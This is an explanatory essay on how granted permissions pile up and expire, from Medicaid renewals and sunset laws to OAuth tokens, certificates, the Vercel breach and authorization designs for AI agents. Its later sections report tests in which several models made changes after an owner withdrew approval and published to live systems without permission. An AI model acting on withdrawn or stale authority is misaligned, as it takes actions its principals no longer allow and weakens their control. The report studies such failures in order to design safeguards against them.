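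People seem to lose track of how much they spend on subscriptions. Einav and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by the consulting firm West Monroe in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on them. On average they spent more than three times their first guess. Permissions accumulate much as subscriptions do, but they don't appear on a bank statement, so they may be even harder to keep track of.

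### Losing health insurance over a form

Default expiry can also take away things that people want and are entitled to. This happened on a huge scale in 2023 and 2024 with Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. Medicaid cover is a benefit, not a grant of authority, but it can also end because somebody didn't return a form.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, states mostly stopped removing people from Medicaid in return for extra federal money. Enrolment in Medicaid and the related children's programme grew from 71 million in February 2020 to 94 million in March 2023, according to *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. States then had about a year to recheck everyone's eligibility.

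By September 2024 they had removed over 25 million people and renewed cover for over 56 million, according to the health research group KFF. Its percentages work out like this:

| Result | Out of every 100 completed reviews |
|---|---|
| State renewed cover automatically, from data it already had | 42 |
| State renewed cover in another way, usually after the person sent in information | 27 |
| State found the person ineligible | 10 |
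| State removed the person for paperwork reasons | 21 |

States removed twice as many people from Medicaid over paperwork as they found ineligible. Typically, the person had not completed the renewal form, often because the state had sent it to an old address or because it was hard to understand (ABC 17 News, *20 million people lost their Medicaid coverage in the last year*). The federal government had expected about 15 million people to lose coverage, nearly half of them for procedural reasons (Fortune, 2024), but both figures were too low.

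A removal over paperwork isn't always a mistake, since some people had probably found a job with insurance and saw no point in returning the form. But others were left without cover. KFF surveyed about 1,200 adults, of whom about one in five had lost Medicaid. Nearly a quarter of those roughly 240 people were still uninsured, according to The Hill's *Nearly one-quarter of adults booted from Medicaid are still uninsured, survey finds*. KFF's *Despite increases in Medicaid/CHIP enrollment overall in most states* reports that child enrolment fell in 12 states, although Medicaid's income limits are more generous for children, which suggests that some eligible children lost cover.

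States tried extra outreach, and some paused Medicaid removals altogether, but the share of removals due to paperwork stayed high, according to KFF's *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*.

Automatic renewal did more to keep people covered. The state checks information it already holds and, if that confirms that a person qualifies, renews their cover without asking them for anything. The share of renewals made this way rose from 51% in the first month to 70% in the twelfth (KFF). Over the same period, the number of people losing cover each month fell, and the number keeping it rose from 4.1 million to 4.6 million. Automatic renewal can't account for all of this change, because states had started with the people they thought least likely to qualify.

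These Medicaid renewals include an eligibility check, unlike the script that extends an AI permission every December. If the state can't confirm that a person still qualifies, the person has to show that they do. Medicaid can do this because its eligibility rules are fairly clear and income records can often settle the matter.

The café-equipment firm could renew some permissions in the same way. The owner let the assistant buy supplies because the office manager was on leave. If the owner had written that reason into the permission, the firm's software could have extended it for as long as the calendar showed the manager as away, and then prompted the owner to decide. But no record can confirm that an assistant is good at choosing job applicants, so a person has to check that.

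An accidental lapse usually does less harm at the firm than in Medicaid, where somebody may go without treatment. The owner can restore a permission in a minute. But the lapse may hurt someone other than the person who forgot to renew. If the email permission lapses while the owner is on holiday, a café with a broken espresso machine gets no reply. Warning two people a week beforehand would prevent most such cases, and having a colleague who can answer emails would limit the harm from the rest.

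### Whether an end date makes people readier to say yes

The newspaper's auto-renewing offers attracted 35% fewer subscribers during the trial period than the offers that ended by default. If the same holds for authority, people will make more grants when those grants have expiry dates. Critics of temporary security powers have long suspected that legislators approve such powers more readily because they expire.

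Bills with end dates pass more often than permanent ones in the US Congress. *Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) examined bills from the Congress of 2007–2009. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports that the study's random sample contained 1,025 bills, and that 13% of those with a sunset provision became law, compared with 5% of permanent ones.

The raw comparison could understate how much sunsets help bills pass, because legislators may add end dates to bills that are in trouble. It could also overstate the effect, because many routine funding bills have a time limit and would pass anyway. To get around this, Fagan and Bilgel used the legislator's number of children, on the assumption that it affects whether a legislator adds an end date but has no other connection with whether the bill passes.

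By one estimate, a sunset provision raises a bill's chance of passing by 60% on average, and by about 20% for the bills that already had one. If these are relative increases, the first would raise a 5% chance to 8%. The second would mean that the bills with sunsets, 13% of which passed, would have passed about 11% of the time without them. Most of the gap between 5% and 13% would then come from the kind of bill that gets an end date, not from the end date itself.

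Even these estimates could be biased, because legislators with more children may also be older, more senior or more often from one party, and any of these could affect whether their bills pass. The study is decent evidence that sunsets make a bill somewhat more likely to pass, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Underhill and Ayres tested how expiry terms affect support for a law, using 1,639 American adults recruited online in 2019. Each person read about one proposed law, which aimed either to reduce drug overdoses or to improve the health of people on Medicaid. The law took a liberal, neutral or conservative approach. It was permanent, expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, or expired after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked. Participants rated their support from 1 to 7.

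Overall, the end date made almost no difference. An ordinary sunset changed average support by less than 0.01 points and the conditional one by about 0.06, both well within the range of chance. The effect appeared in only one group of opponents:

| Average support, 1 to 7 | No end date | Five-year sunset | Sunset unless the law worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, on conservative laws | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
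| Conservatives, on liberal laws | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |

Liberals became less hostile to conservative laws, though on average they still opposed them. Conservatives' views didn't change. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, because one side compromises and the other doesn't. They had expected both sides to respond equally, and they looked at many outcomes in fairly small groups, so the difference may not replicate. Both laws also had rather liberal goals, which may have made liberals more willing to try anything that might achieve them.

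Another of their results may matter more for AI. Participants thought Congress would be less likely to keep an ineffective law if it had an end date. That belief is reasonable, but it could make people too relaxed, as France's extension of its AI surveillance suggests.

Neither study is about handing authority to software, and rating an imaginary law is very different from letting an assistant answer your customers. The newspaper experiment is closer, because people were making a real choice about something of their own. But if end dates mainly make opponents less opposed, an end date at the café-equipment firm might win over a sceptical office manager who would otherwise have blocked automatic screening.

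Whether expiry reduces accumulated delegation depends on the renewal rate. Suppose the owner would agree to ten standing grants, or to fifteen if each one ended after a year. The 50% increase comes from the newspaper example and could easily be too high for AI. If the owner renews 80% of the grants each year, twelve remain after the first round, still more than ten, and between nine and ten remain after the second. At a renewal rate of 95%, it would take eight rounds to get below ten, and by then the firm would have made many other grants.

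More generally, if expiry dates increase the number of grants by a share *x*, the total falls below its old level in the first round only if the renewal rate is under 1/(1 + *x*). This threshold is 67% for a 50% increase and 91% for a 10% increase. The calculation assumes that the owner would never have withdrawn any of the standing grants. That slightly overstates how long they last, but the subscription studies suggest that people are slow to withdraw such things.

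The extra grants aren't necessarily bad, because a short trial is a sensible way to find out whether an assistant can do a job. But an owner who agrees to a grant only because it lasts three months should ask whether they would accept it for three years.

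## Just-in-time access and expiring tokens in computer systems

Permissions in computer systems expire far more often than laws do. A program with access to someone's email account may hold a credential that lasts an hour, and the certificate that proves a website's identity now lasts at most 200 days. But software usually renews these credentials automatically, so thousands of expiry dates can pass without anyone asking whether the program should still have access.

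### Why permissions pile up at work

Suppose a payroll clerk moves to purchasing and later runs the warehouse. She gets new permissions quickly each time because she can't do the new job without them. Nobody is in a hurry to remove the old ones, so she may still be able to change people's salaries when she runs the warehouse.

Kern's dissertation on how organisations manage access to their systems, *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (2026), explains that access rules go out of date as employees' responsibilities change, and that organisations grant new permissions too freely. For *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (2024), Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues asked ten specialists in Germany what share of permissions in medium and large organisations goes beyond what people need. The average answer was 22.8%. This is only an informed guess, but all ten had at least five years' experience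 in the field.

The people who could remove old permissions have little reason to. A manager who wrongly removes one gets a complaint from the employee and takes the blame alone. If the manager wrongly keeps one, probably nobody notices, and everyone who approved it earlier shares the responsibility.

### How just-in-time access works

Just-in-time access means giving someone a powerful permission only when they ask for it, and removing it automatically a short time later. In Microsoft's version, Privileged Identity Management, it works like this:

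1. An administrator makes an employee eligible for a role, such as managing other people's accounts. The employee can't use the role yet.
2. When the employee needs the role, they ask to activate it, choose how long they need it and type a reason.
3. Depending on the settings, they may have to prove their identity again, and a colleague may have to approve the request.
4. The employee uses the role.
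5. The role switches off when the time is up. Administrators can set the maximum anywhere from one hour to 24, according to Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Identity Management*.

An employee who needs the role for two hours a week would hold it for about 1% of the year. A thief who stole their password at any other time would have to activate the role first, which might mean passing another identity check or getting a colleague's approval.

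However, only the activation has to expire. Eligibility can be permanent, so the former payroll clerk might still be able to activate the payroll role years after moving to the warehouse. Nobody has to reconsider their eligibility unless an administrator gives it an end date.

If the eligibility does have an end date, the employee can request an extension. Microsoft tells administrators that they don't need to manage expiry themselves and can wait for requests to arrive "for simple approval or denial". The eligibility still expires by default if nobody approves the request. But the employee starts the process, and an administrator with forty requests waiting could easily approve them all without reviewing them.

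Asking for a reason doesn't guarantee much thought either. One specialist interviewed by Baumer and colleagues required reviewers to write a note about each permission, and one reviewer typed question marks into every box.

Just-in-time access suits occasional work. The café-equipment firm's assistant could ask for permission to buy parts, place the order and lose the permission an hour later. Just-in-time access wouldn't suit answering customers' emails, because the assistant does that all day.

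### How carefully managers review access

The more traditional remedy is an access review, in which managers periodically go through a list of permissions and confirm or remove each one. Regulations on company accounts, banking and health data require these reviews, usually once a year. In a large organisation, hundreds of managers may have to judge hundreds of thousands of permissions.

Access reviews are tedious, and managers often don't have the knowledge to do them well. The names of permissions may mean nothing to them, and an employee may have an unusual permission for a good reason, such as covering for a colleague on leave. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed people about these reviews and designed a clearer screen for doing them. In a test with 340 participants, the new screen made reviewing more efficient than two commercial systems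 did in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one task and reduced it in another.

Kern describes a real review that covered 10,891 employees at a large telecommunications company and produced 71,464 decisions. Reviewers kept 93.9% of the permissions, so they removed about 6%. Baumer and colleagues, apparently citing the same study, say that reviewers removed only 1.2%. The figures are hard to reconcile, but both are far below the roughly one fifth of permissions that the specialists would expect to be unnecessary.

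That gap doesn't prove the managers were careless, since earlier reviews might have left this company with fewer unnecessary permissions than most. Kern and three colleagues found more direct evidence of mistakes. They trained a simple model on each reviewer's past decisions, then looked for approvals that the models of other reviewers would have rejected. In one part of the data, this method picked out 33 suspicious decisions, and the company's experts agreed that 30 were errors. This result doesn't show how many errors the method missed.

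### An experiment with different defaults

Baumer and colleagues also tested whether the default changes how people review permissions. They gave 102 university students a one-page description of an imaginary marketing department and asked them to judge 160 permissions, half of which were unnecessary. One group saw no preselected answer, another saw "keep" preselected for every permission, and the third saw "remove" preselected.

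| | Nothing preselected | "Keep" preselected | "Remove" preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions kept (the correct share was 50%) | 57.8% | 58.7% | 51.8% |
| Average time | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 21 minutes |

Preselecting "remove" led students to remove about ten more permissions each, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, because some of the extra removals were mistakes. Preselecting "keep" made little difference, perhaps because people already tend to leave existing permissions alone.

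Without any preselection, the students removed roughly 60 of the 80 unnecessary permissions, based on the published averages, and about eight that people needed. That's a decent result, and much better than the telecommunications company's figures would suggest. But the students had all the information they needed on one page, and nobody would be angry with them for removing a permission. Two of the researchers also worked for the company that makes the review software, although the results don't make it look especially good.

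One student in the "keep" group accepted all 160 permissions, and one in the "remove" group rejected all 160. Two people are too few to prove anything, but they illustrate how a default mostly determines the outcome for people who aren't paying attention.

### When a reviewer doesn't answer

Some managers never complete the review at all. Microsoft's review software lets the organisation choose in advance what happens to the permissions they ignore:

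| Setting | What happens if no reviewer responds |
|---|---|
| No change | The person keeps their access |
| Approve access | The system approves the person's access |
| Take recommendations | The system follows its own recommendation, for example to remove people who haven't signed in for 30 days |
| Remove access | The person loses their access |

The last setting turns a periodic review into default expiry only if the organisation also lets the system apply the results automatically. Otherwise, access continues until an administrator applies them.

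"Take recommendations" is a sensible compromise for people who have stopped using a system. It would be a poor check on an AI assistant that signs in every day, because regular use shows only that the assistant is active. It may often use a purchasing permission that people have forgotten about.

Microsoft warns that removing access by default could lock everyone out of the system under review if reviewers fail to respond. For the most powerful administrator roles, Tenable's security checklist *5.3.3 (L1) Ensure 'Access reviews' for privileged roles are configured* recommends "No change" as the default, which leaves access in place, and warns that the wrong setting could disable the accounts that administrators keep for emergencies.

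By contrast, Microsoft recommends "Remove access" in an example about employees who have an exception to a company rule. The employees first say whether they still need the exception, then their managers decide, and the owners of the exception review only the remaining cases. Someone who forgets to respond goes back to following the normal rule, which is a workable fallback. An organisation that loses its emergency accounts may have no fallback, so its most powerful permissions can end up with the weakest expiry rule.

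### The one-hour token that lasts for months

AI assistants usually access people's accounts through OAuth, an open standard that lets someone authorize an app without giving it their password. The app receives a token, a digital credential that it sends with each request to read or change something.

An app often has two tokens. The access token opens the account but usually expires soon. The refresh token lasts much longer, and the app can exchange it for a new access token whenever the old one expires. Agarwal (2026) notes in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* that Google issues both kinds and that apps store them on their own servers.

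OAuth leaves the lifetimes to each service. Suppose the café-equipment firm's calendar provider issues access tokens for one hour and refresh tokens for 180 days:

| Time | What happens | Does the owner decide anything? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 9:00 | The owner clicks "Allow", and the assistant receives both tokens | Yes |
| 1 March, 10:00 | The access token expires, and the assistant uses the refresh token to get another | No |
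| Every hour until late August | The same exchange happens again | No |
| 28 August, 9:00 | The refresh token expires, and the assistant stops unless the owner clicks "Allow" again | Yes |

If the assistant works around the clock, it will use 4,320 access tokens in those 180 days, all from one click. The real length of the grant is that of the refresh token, though somebody who saw only the first token might think the owner had granted access for an hour. Access can last slightly longer than the refresh token, because an access token issued at 8:59 on the last morning could work until 9:59.

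Some services issue a new refresh token with each exchange and restart the expiration period. The assistant's access then ends only if it goes 180 days without connecting. That is a good way to remove forgotten apps, but an assistant in daily use could keep its access forever.

The owner can also revoke the grant early by disconnecting the assistant. The provider then cancels the refresh token, so the assistant can't get new access tokens. The current one may still work for the rest of its hour, because many services accept an access token without checking whether it has been cancelled. Short-lived access tokens therefore limit how long a thief can use a stolen one and how long the assistant can carry on after the owner has told it to stop, but they don't make the owner reconsider the grant.

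### Why website certificates will last only 47 days

Every secure website has a certificate that lets a browser check it has reached the real site. The rules originally let a certificate last five years. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets these rules, voted to shorten the maximum from 398 days to 47 (*Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025).

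No member voted against the change. The four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) and 25 certificate issuers supported it, and five issuers abstained.

The CA/Browser Forum gives several reasons for shortening the lifetimes of certificates. A certificate records what was true on its issue date, so the longer it lasts, the more likely it is to be wrong. For example, a company might sell its web address while still holding a valid certificate for it. Shorter lifetimes also limit the damage from certificates issued by mistake and make it easier to replace an encryption method that turns out to be weak.

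An issuer can revoke a bad certificate, but this works only if the issuer acts in time and the revocation reaches browsers. Checking with the issuer can slow down a page, and sometimes the check fails. Expiry is much more dependable because the browser only has to compare a date with its clock. AI permissions that expire by default have the same advantage. They stop working on schedule even if nobody notices a problem, whereas revoking one requires somebody to notice the problem and send an instruction that reaches the right system.

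But the new limits make renewal by hand impractical. An organisation with 500 certificates had to renew about 460 a year under the 398-day limit, and will have to renew nearly 3,900 a year, or more than ten a day, under the 47-day limit. Missing one could take a website offline. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate*, a guide for its staff, therefore "highly" recommends automatic renewal to anyone who still renews by hand.

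Renewal can depend on a fresh check. From March 2029, an issuer can issue a certificate only if it has checked within the previous ten days that the requester controls the web address. US states similarly check income records before renewing Medicaid automatically. Software can do the certificate check but can't decide whether the organisation still needs the website.

In December 2018, up to 32 million people on the O2 network in the UK lost mobile data for most of a day. Ericsson, which supplied O2's equipment, traced the failure to an expired certificate in its software. Nobody had decided to cut off O2's customers, and the expiry drew the companies' attention only after the network had failed.

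### The Vercel breach of 2026

In 2026, an AI tool's lasting access to one employee's account led to a serious breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and apps. Vercel and Context.ai, the small company that made the tool, have published reports on the breach.

Context.ai launched its AI Office Suite in June 2025. Users could let its AI agents write documents and act in their other apps. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel was not a customer, but its Google Workspace settings appear to have let the employee make this grant.

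An intruder got into Context.ai's servers and probably stole some users' OAuth tokens. Context.ai discovered the intrusion in March 2026, brought in investigators and closed the servers. But it learned about the stolen tokens only in April, partly from Vercel. By then, the thief had used one of the tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to reach the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker could read website settings that some customers had stored, which may have included passwords and keys to other services. Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October, six months after making it public.

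One grant to an office tool had created a way to reach other companies' secrets. The employee who clicked "Allow All" was probably thinking about documents and spreadsheets, not everything else the Google account could access. Accumulated delegation can be hard to see partly because one permission may lead to many others.

Delegated access had also accumulated at Context.ai. Vercel says that the attack on the company's tool potentially affected hundreds of users in many organisations. Each had granted access to a small company, and the combined grants made it a very attractive target. No user could have seen that total by reviewing their own permissions.

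An expiry date might have prevented the breach. Neither company has said when the employee made the grant or whether they were still using the tool. If they had tried it once in the summer of 2025 and forgotten about it, a 30-day limit would have ended the access months before the theft, but if they were using it every week, they would probably have renewed the grant. A rule against connecting unapproved apps would have worked in either case, and a narrower grant would at least have limited the damage.

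Closing the tool's servers did not end the access either, because the thief already had a copy of the token and Google decides whether to accept it. Similarly, Vercel warned customers that deleting their accounts would not make them safe, since the stolen keys might still open other systems. Customers had to replace each key before deleting their accounts.

### Stopping thieves and making owners think again

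An expiry date on a digital permission can limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential, or it can make the principal reconsider the grant. These purposes are easy to confuse because the permission ends on a set date in both cases.

| Arrangement | How it limits theft or misuse | When somebody has to reconsider the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Just-in-time role with permanent eligibility | The role is active for a few hours at a time | Possibly never, although somebody may approve each use |
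| One-hour access token with a 180-day refresh token | A stolen access token works for up to an hour, but a stolen refresh token may work for months | After 180 days, or never if the clock restarts |
| 47-day website certificate that renews automatically | A stolen certificate key is useful for up to 47 days | Never, unless the renewal fails |
| Yearly access review set to "No change" | It doesn't, unless a reviewer removes the access | Never, because ignoring the review keeps the access |
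| Yearly access review set to "Remove access" | Unreviewed access ends once a year | Every year, if the person is to keep the access |

Unlike the certificate, the access in the last row requires somebody to approve it, though they may do so without thinking.

The two purposes also call for different expiry periods. A shorter period is nearly always better for protecting against theft, as long as renewals work, because software can easily renew a token every hour. But an owner who had to approve the same calendar permission every hour would soon stop reading the request or ask for a way to automate the approval. Similarly, when website certificates lasted a year or more, a person could reasonably renew each one and might notice that a site was no longer needed. At 47 days, that person has to hand the job to software.

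The owner of the café-equipment firm should therefore use two limits. The assistant's access token could expire every hour and renew automatically, while the refresh token could end after six months, however often the assistant had used it. The owner would then have to sign in and grant access again, ideally after seeing what the assistant had done with it, because an owner who sees only another "Allow" button will probably click it.

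Even with both limits in place, nobody may be checking an agent's total permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on controlling what AI agents may do, lists limits on aggregation among the main problems that existing methods leave unsolved. It also notes that agents can combine tools from different organisations and systems. The café-equipment firm would have this problem because each provider's sign-in screen would show only the permission for that provider.

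## Permissions for AI agents that end with the task

Tokens and certificates expire at a set time, but an AI agent needs a permission for as long as its task takes, which can be hard to predict. Suppose the café-equipment firm's owner asks the assistant to correct the prices on the firm's website and gives it access for an hour. If the job takes ten minutes, the assistant can change the site for fifty minutes after finishing. If the job takes seventy minutes, the permission expires while some prices are still wrong.

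Surapani and colleagues note both problems, and add that a request that is proper as the first step of a task can be improper as the fiftieth, after the work has passed through several agents. Zhou and Zhang explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) that agents often discover what they need only after seeing their first results. Whoever sets the time limit therefore has to guess how long the agent will need access.

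A grant can instead end on an event, such as the completion of the task. A principal can also combine an event with a time limit. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) gives an example in which a user, Bob, lets an agent act for him for one hour within one project. The agent loses access to Bob's folder when the hour is up or when its session leaves the project, whichever comes first. The time limit ensures that access ends even if the event never happens.

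### One extra file for one subtask

PORTICO is a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and decides which of the agent's actions go ahead. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes how it handles a small programming job. The agent has to add an optional time limit to a program's main file and then pass that setting on to a second file. Before it starts, a written contract lists the files it may use from the beginning, the extra files it may ask for, the events that end the extra access, and the files it may never open. The job then goes like this:

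1. **Start.** The agent can work on the main file and run its tests. It asks to read some packaging notes, and PORTICO refuses because the contract forbids it.
2. **Request.** The agent asks for the second file.
3. **Grant.** The contract allows this on request, so PORTICO issues a temporary code that works only for that file and that grant.
4. **Use.** The agent reads and edits the file.
5. **Closure.** The tests pass. PORTICO ends the grant and removes the code from the agent's options before its next step.
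6. **Refusal.** The agent tries the old code again, and PORTICO blocks the attempt before anything happens.

The agent may still remember what was in the file. PORTICO takes away only the ability to open or change it.

PORTICO ends a grant only on evidence from a source it trusts, such as a test it ran itself, the software that manages the workflow, or a person who has signed in. The grant doesn't change if the agent just writes that it has finished or needs more time. Once the grant ends, the agent can regain access only after a new event, such as a new subtask or a person's approval. The agent therefore can't extend its own authority the way a US president can by renewing a national emergency.

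### What closing the grant achieves and costs

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never took them back. The agent completed its task in all ten runs under each system. When it later tried to reuse the extra permission, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other system allowed all ten. In six scripted cases, the agent tried to make a forbidden change with an old permission, which always failed under PORTICO and always succeeded under the other system. Six cases with a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, gave the same result.

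These tests are very small, and the outcome follows almost directly from the design, since a system that never revokes permissions can't refuse an old one. They confirm that the mechanism works and that ending access didn't stop the agent from finishing these particular jobs. They don't measure how often agents misuse leftover permissions in ordinary work, because the reuse was deliberately built into the tests.

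Larger tests show that tight permissions have a cost. One set of 37 coding tasks included many that needed extra files partway through:

| Permissions | Share of runs completed | Share of runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Starting permissions only | 21% | 100% |
| PORTICO, with extra files on request | 87% | 100% |
| A fixed, broader list for the whole task | 97% | 92% |

Most of the difference came from letting agents request more permissions. A principal who gives an agent very few permissions and no way to request more will mostly get unfinished work.

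Closing grants too early can also leave work unfinished. In a supplementary set of 42 runs on real software projects, the agent completed 31 under PORTICO and all 42 when the system never revoked anything. Santos-Grueiro blames contracts that closed grants too soon or gave no way to reopen them, and agents that didn't ask for a new grant. A grant that ends on an event can therefore interrupt work just as one that ends at a set time can. The café-equipment firm, for example, would do better to end the assistant's purchasing permission when the part arrives than when the assistant places the order. Otherwise the assistant couldn't order a substitute if the supplier replied that the part was out of stock.

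Answering customers' emails has no end point, so an AI assistant's permission to do it needs to expire on a set date or after an event outside the work, such as a change of the model behind the assistant.

### Checking authority at the moment of the effect

Ending a grant on time achieves little if the system checked the approval earlier and doesn't check it again. Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes an agent approved to release a new version of some software. The owner withdraws the approval while the agent is preparing the release. The software hasn't changed, so the release service confirms that it has the right version and sends it out. The task looks successful, although the release is no longer authorised.

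The same paper classifies 17 security advisories for three agent products: OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. These advisories are public notices about faults that the makers have since fixed. In five cases, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed. For example, a product still treated a user's approval of a script as valid after someone had rewritten the script.

In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered, such as transferring a file on a different machine from the one the user had approved. Expiry would have done little to prevent this, because even a recent approval can be for a different action. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the split may not hold for other products.

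Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. When a service is about to make a change permanent, it must confirm that a current approval covers exactly that change and that the facts behind the approval still hold. It must do the check and the change in a single step, so that nothing can happen in between.

All the evidence must also belong to the same approval. Suppose the café-equipment firm's owner approves an order for a grinder at $180. The supplier raises the price to $195, and the office manager approves the new price but then withdraws her approval. The owner's approval is still in force. If the software checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether anyone has approved the current price, both checks pass and it places a $195 order that nobody now approves. Commit-time authorization would block the order because neither approval meets both conditions.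 So far, this error has appeared only in cases built to test for it.

When one company keeps the approvals and another makes the change, checking the approval and making the change can't be a single step. The approval service instead issues a single-use reservation that expires within seconds. Withdrawing the approval during those seconds doesn't cancel the reservation, so the permission still depends on a time limit, though a very short one. In tests, the checking software added less than a thousandth of a second on average to a process that took about a twentieth of a second.

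### How five models behaved when an approval changed

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models would follow the rule without a service to enforce it. Each model did 18 office-style tasks, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. The model received no notice, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. Each model did 36 runs in each of these three setups.

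| Model | Unauthorised changes, no notice | With a notice | With a status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safety filters refused many of its requests.

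The first column makes the models look worse than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs without a notice they could not have found out about the change. In the other 14, they could have found out with their ordinary tools, but GPT made 8 unauthorised changes, Sonnet 9 and Gemma 13.

A notice worked very well for the three strongest models, but a status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none. People who can review their app permissions at any time but never do have much the same problem.

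Even a careful model can't always prevent an unauthorised change. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve an action and then carries it out without consulting the model again. When the owner changed something between approval and execution, LangChain still made all 28 of the affected changes in the test. The Qwen model often sent its change together with its preparations, before a notice could arrive. The service that makes the change therefore has to do the final check.

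In another experiment, GPT, Fable and Sonnet had the task of fixing bugs and publishing the result to a live system, but the owner withdrew permission to publish without telling them. Without a final check, all twelve attempts went live. The code passed its tests every time, so the quality of the work gave no sign of the problem. With the check, none went live. In eleven of twelve cases the agent instead published to a test site, which the instructions had named as the alternative and for which it had separate permission. In the twelfth it stopped.

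The rule can also be too strict. In one set of tests, an approval covered the whole record the agent was editing, so a change to a field unrelated to the task cancelled the approval. Each model had three or four changes refused for that reason. Somebody has to decide which facts an approval depends on, and a long list will produce many pointless refusals.

### Permissions that an agent passes on

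Agents increasingly give parts of a job to other agents. The permissions they pass on could outlast their source, like the surveillance orders made under Section 702. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes two rules to prevent this. An agent can't give another agent a permission for longer than it holds that permission itself. And each action needs a permission that is still in force at every link in the chain, back to the person who started it.

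Both rules are necessary. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to find a new supplier, and the work passes through two more agents:

| Permission | Starts | Length | Would end on its own | Really ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner to assistant | 9:00 | 120 minutes | 11:00 | 11:00 |
| Assistant to research agent | 9:30 | 60 minutes | 10:30 | 10:30 |
| Research agent to price checker | 10:15 | 60 minutes | 11:15 | 10:30 |

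The lengths meet the first rule because none is longer than the one before. But the price checker started late, so its one-hour permission would run fifteen minutes past the owner's original limit. Under the second rule, it must stop at 10:30, when the research agent's permission ends. In general, the effective limit is the earliest end time in the chain.

Tallam also forbids permissions without an end date. If a job needs long-lasting authority, a controller has to renew it at intervals and record each renewal. This would give investigators a good record, but the controller can be software, so a firm could comply fully by using a script that renews a permission every December.

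Stopping the agents doesn't necessarily stop the actions they have already started. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case where a user cancels a task, revokes the agent's token and sees its program close. But another company's queue has already accepted an instruction from the agent and carries it out later. At the café-equipment firm, the instruction might be an order the assistant scheduled with a supplier for Friday.

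Zhu and Wang propose that when a task ends, every service involved should block new actions under the old authority and account for whatever it had already accepted. Work that another person has independently and validly authorised could continue, whereas shutting down everything connected to the task would stop it. If a service doesn't answer before the timeout, the result is "indeterminate", never a successful shutdown. In their small test, which used no real outside services, cancelling the task alone let a late action through, but the block stopped it.

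The method can't undo an order that a supplier has already shipped, and it needs the cooperation of every company in the chain.

### Standing permission for low-stakes work

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose just-in-time access for high-stakes work, in healthcare for example. This access would last only as long as the task and require a person's approval where appropriate. For routine work that is low-stakes and easy to reverse, they would give agents standing permissions, based on facts that others can verify, such as a current safety certificate or a good enough record.

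Standing permissions would still depend on good conduct. If an agent's reputation score dropped suddenly, or monitoring software detected suspicious behaviour, the system would immediately cancel the agent's tokens along the whole chain of agents. At certain points in a long chain, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything agents further down did, or stop and ask the person at the top to renew its authority. This is only a proposed design, and the agent markets and reputation scores it relies on mostly don't exist yet.

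The main reason to spare low-stakes work from frequent approval requests is that people have limited attention. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people will start to approve requests by habit if they come too often. Surapani and colleagues warn that tired users also choose broad "remember my approval" options. Very short permissions could then produce the standing grants they were supposed to replace. But too few requests leave outdated authority in place. Neither paper measures what frequency best balances these risks.

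But delegation accumulates largely through work that looks low-stakes, so under the DeepMind proposal most of the café-equipment firm's grants could have stayed in force indefinitely.

As a partial answer, Tomašev and colleagues want organisations to write their permission rules as code, so that software can check whether the combined effect of many grants stays within set limits. The firm could have a rule that no system may both choose suppliers and answer suppliers' complaints, and software could test every new grant against it. This would have caught one of the worst combinations in the example, but only if somebody had thought of the rule beforehand. It is much harder to write a rule for when an assistant is doing too much overall.

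### When the tasks keep coming

These designs limit how long an agent keeps a permission, but not how many tasks people give it. Suppose the owner gives the assistant 40 small tasks in an eight-hour day, and each needs a permission for fifteen minutes. At five tasks an hour, the assistant holds an average of 1.25 permissions at a time. If the owner later assigns 160 tasks a day, the average rises to only five. Anyone who looked at the assistant's current permissions would see a handful, all due to end within minutes, even if it was making most of the firm's decisions.

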